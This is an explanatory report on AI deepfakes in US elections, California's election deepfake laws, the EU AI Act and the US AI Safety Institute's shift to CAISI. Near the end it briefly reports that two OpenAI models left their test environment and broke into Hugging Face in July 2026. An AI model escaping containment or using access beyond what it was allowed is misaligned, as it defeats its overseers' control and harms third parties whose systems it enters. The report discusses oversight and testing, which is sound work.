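On Sunday, January 21, 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It opened with one of his favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged Democrats to skip Tuesday's primary and save their votes for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Biden's name was not on the ballot because the national party had not approved the primary's date.

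The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call. Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes, but nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the message.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call while working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers. Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes with commercial voice-cloning software. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

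The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, responded within three weeks. It ruled on February 8 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for using false caller ID, a fine it could have imposed even if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

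New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the call but argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll without the national party's approval, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. The regulator succeeded where the prosecutors failed, but its case relied on a rule about phone numbers, not on the deception of voters.

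### California's election laws in court

On September 17, 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed three laws on election deepfakes.

| Law | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2655 | Large online platforms must remove or label deceptive election content and act on reports within 72 hours | Struck down in August 2025 under a federal law that protects platforms |
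| AB 2839 | Nobody may knowingly and maliciously spread materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election | Largely blocked in October 2024 and struck down in August 2025 under the First Amendment |
| AB 2355 | Political committees must label advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered | Not challenged in the same case |

Christopher Kohls, who brought the challenge, had made a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Musk shared it in July, and Newsom replied that such videos should be illegal. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. The platform X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later also challenged the laws.

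Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, a month before the election. The First Amendment protects much false speech, and it protects political speech most strongly. A law that singles out speech for its content survives only if the state has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a strong interest in honest elections but called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law covered content merely likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, which goes well beyond defamation, and it let candidates and other viewers sue. He thought defamation law and public rebuttal would harm free speech less.

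The law allowed parody with a label, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's video, it would have filled the screen. At first, Mendez left in place only a disclosure rule for audio-only messages.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 on different grounds. He ruled that its requirement to remove content conflicted with Section 230 of a 1996 federal law, which generally prevents states from holding a website liable for what its users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, so the ruling gives other states little guidance on free speech. Under the ruling, a state that wants platforms to take down election deepfakes probably needs Congress to change Section 230 first. Requiring labels on paid political advertising is legally safer, because courts have long accepted campaign disclosure rules.

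### How much deception there was in 2024

Surveys in 2024 found much less AI deception in elections than many people had feared. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world that *Wired* had collected. They judged that half had no deceptive intent, such as campaigns' use of AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive half, they argued that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

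The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 16 cases of AI-made deception that spread widely online during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024.

These samples have different gaps. Journalists notice striking fakes more readily than dull ones, and researchers who look for viral posts miss private messages and phone calls, which is how the New Hampshire recording spread. Meta's percentage depends on what its fact-checkers chose to examine, and the company had an interest in a low number. Still, methods this different would be unlikely to all miss a large number of convincing fakes on the main public platforms.

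None of them measured whether fakes changed votes. That would require knowing who saw a fake, whether they believed it and how they would have voted without seeing it. In a close race, a recording that reached a few thousand persuadable voters could matter more than a famous parody seen by millions.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. This comparison comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a Nieman Lab notice that credits the fact-checking organisation Poynter. The ratio is so large mainly because spending in 2024 was very low. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political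 advertising, detected less than $50,000 of such spending that year.

Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that the group had found 33 advertisements and about $20 million in spending by May 2026, and 164 advertisements and just under $80 million by early September. By October 11 it had found 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending. Its researchers find the advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and their own viewing, and they consider the totals an undercount because AI is often hard to detect. The totals may have grown partly because the researchers had more time to search.

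Even so, AI advertisements remained a small part of campaign spending. In the two weeks to October 11 alone, the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races, according to figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That is more than three times the spending on AI advertisements that the group had found in all races up to then.

Republican campaigns and groups paid for most of the advertisements. Deck puts their share at 90%, while in the October data they accounted for 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending. Rogelberg reported that Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributed the partisan gap to the party's friendlier view of AI.

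The spending totals include advertisements that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, so they do not measure deception. Other advertisements showed opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an advertisement in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that, as a legislator, he had tried to ban such deepfakes "because they are misleading".

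More than 70% of the videos in the October count carried no notice that AI had helped make them. No federal rule requires one. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blamed the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. Labels may not be enough, however. Ridout told Rogelberg that a false claim can influence voters even when they recognise the video as AI, and that others may stop believing anything they see from a campaign.

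## The EU AI Act and the US AI Safety Institute

The European Union's AI Act has required political campaigns to label the deepfakes they publish since August 2, 2026. No federal law in the United States requires this. The Act also covers hiring software and the most powerful AI models. In 2024 the United States had no comparable law and relied on the AI Safety Institute, which could test a company's model only if the company agreed.

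### How the AI Act became law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, and negotiators added rules for models like GPT-4 after ChatGPT's success. The European Parliament approved the text on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council, where member states' governments vote, adopted it on May 21, and it entered into force on August 1. It applies directly in all 27 member states, so companies deal with one text, although national authorities do much of the enforcement.

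### What the Act requires

The Act bans a short list of uses, which Meyer (2024) summarised on the day of the vote in *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*. The banned uses include manipulating people with subliminal techniques, scoring citizens on their social behaviour and inferring employees' emotions at work. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people or suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent terrorist attack.

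The Act's high-risk category covers AI used in recruitment, public services, visa decisions, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that keeps a product safe. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and make sure a person can oversee it. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants checks its own compliance before selling the program. An employer that uses the program must monitor it and tell applicants about it. Colorado's original law put similar duties on employers.

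The transparency duties apply to more ordinary products. Chatbot users must be told they are dealing with a machine, AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect, and deepfakes need a visible label. Obvious satire needs only a notice that does not spoil the work, whereas California's AB 2839 would have required a label that filled the screen on Kohls's parody.

A separate set of rules covers *general-purpose AI models*, the Act's term for models that can perform many tasks. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model openly do not have to keep the documentation unless the model poses a *systemic risk*.

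The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum training cost. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is not dangerous, but the Commission decides. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

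Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site. In both cases the percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice and €300 million for breaking the model rules. Both figures are far above SB 1047's maximum of about $10 million for a first violation involving a model just over the bill's threshold.

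### What companies and rights groups objected to

In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the draft Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Two years later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. One of their complaints was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. This objection was sound, because a manufacturer cannot easily design a product to meet an unwritten standard. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) names the missing standards as one reason the EU later moved its deadlines.

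Digital rights groups thought the law too weak. On the day of the Parliament's vote, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and the police. The groups objected to the exceptions for live facial recognition, the lighter rules for policing and migration, and the exclusion of AI used for national security. They also disliked a clause that lets a provider decide that its product is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Colorado's legislators used the same phrase, but the EU version is stricter because a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. The provider still judges its own product first.

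### What applies in December 2026

In June 2026 the Parliament approved a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

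| Rules | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | In force |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026 | In force; AI generators already on sale had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 | In force |
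| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | December 2, 2027 | Delayed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys | August 2, 2028 | Delayed from August 2027 |

The 16-month delay for hiring and lending systems may have a much longer effect. Orrick notes that a system on the market by December 2, 2027, falls under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it later. An employer could buy applicant-ranking software in November 2027 and keep using it for years outside those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

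The amendments also made parts of the law stricter. They added the bans on sexual imagery after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok and gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. They did not postpone the duties on those models.

### The AI Safety Institute in 2024

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had helped draft the order at the White House.

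Kelly set out her plans at a public event on July 31, 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute would test new models before release, write guidance for developers and do research to improve the testing and guidance. She said it was "not a regulatory organization" because the technology was so new that the institute had to be nimble. She also thought companies had good reason to cooperate, since a serious accident would put customers off.

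Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why the government was needed if companies already had that incentive. Kelly answered that federal agencies have expertise in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that laboratories and nonprofits were producing competing standards that someone had to bring together. This is a good argument for government testing, but it doesn't show that testing should be optional.

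The institute had published its first draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, five days earlier. "Dual-use" means that the same ability can help or harm, as when a model that writes useful software also helps someone write an attack. The draft set out seven objectives, and the public had 45 days to comment. It encouraged developers to publish more about their tests and safeguards and to give outsiders a way to report problems. The guidance was voluntary, but Allen suggested that a bank could ask an AI supplier whether it followed it, and Kelly agreed.

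One measure in Biden's order was compulsory. Developers had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and report the results of their safety tests. Another Commerce Department bureau was responsible for the rules and had not finished them by July. Kelly said most models then on the market had taken up to about 10^25 operations. The American threshold was therefore set for the next generation of models, while the EU's was close to the amount of computation used for models already on sale. She also warned against looking only at size, because smaller, more efficient models were beginning to beat larger ones on scientific tests. Governor Newsom made a similar point two months later when he vetoed SB 1047.

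On August 29, the day California's Senate gave SB 1047 final approval, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. The announcement does not mention any power to delay a release. The two institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December, so Kelly kept her promise to begin testing that year.

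They did this with little money. The American body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. SB 1047 would have applied only to developers that spent at least ten times the American body's annual budget on a single training run.

In November 2024 the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco. The members were the EU and nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya. Kelly had joked that the purpose was to "bring the nerds together", so that technical staff could agree on how to test models. Allen had explained the benefit with a hypothetical safety score. The EU might require a ten and the United States only a five, but if both measured the score the same way, a company would need only one set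 of tests. The EU's AI Office took part, so the EU could have used the network's methods to enforce a binding law.

### How the institute changed

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order" (The National, 2026), and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute took no part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement renamed the institute but left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Within a week the administration had dropped "safety" from the new name, and on June 3 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

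Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CIO Dive. Testing continued, although his words suggested a sharp break. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a new name for the same core mission, which was a fair reading of the testing work. In May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

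The center's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent head in November. ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had earlier described a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the center's findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it money and influence.

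The official mission of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as described on its NIST page, focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign AI systems and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU, a partner in the 2024 network, is an obvious candidate for that description.

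The center still helps develop tests of AI models. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. Experts wrote realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

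### Binding rules and voluntary testing

The American approach was much quicker. The institute had agreements with two leading developers ten months after Biden's order, whereas the EU took more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforceable rules on general-purpose models. The institute could also hire specialists such as Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

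Cooperation can also give testers better access. NIST says developers frequently give the center models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that a model's refusals would normally hide. The center's agreements also allow classified testing. A company that expects a fine may prefer to share only what the law requires.

A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, or hold back a particular model, without breaking any law, whereas a developer that wants to avoid the EU's rules has to keep its models off the European market. A new government could also change course, and by 2026 the administration had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit its own priorities. In August 2026 the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the text, the measures or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White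 House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Politics also changed the EU's law, as the delays show. Those changes needed votes in the Parliament and the Council, and anyone can read the result, whereas the American administration remade its testing body by announcement.

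The EU's harder problem is whether it can use its powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National authorities were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

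An incident in July 2026 showed how much both systems depend on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

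By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can demand access to the models, order changes and impose fines, none of which the American center can do. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. This includes the 10^25 threshold, because developers count the operations themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those figures itself.
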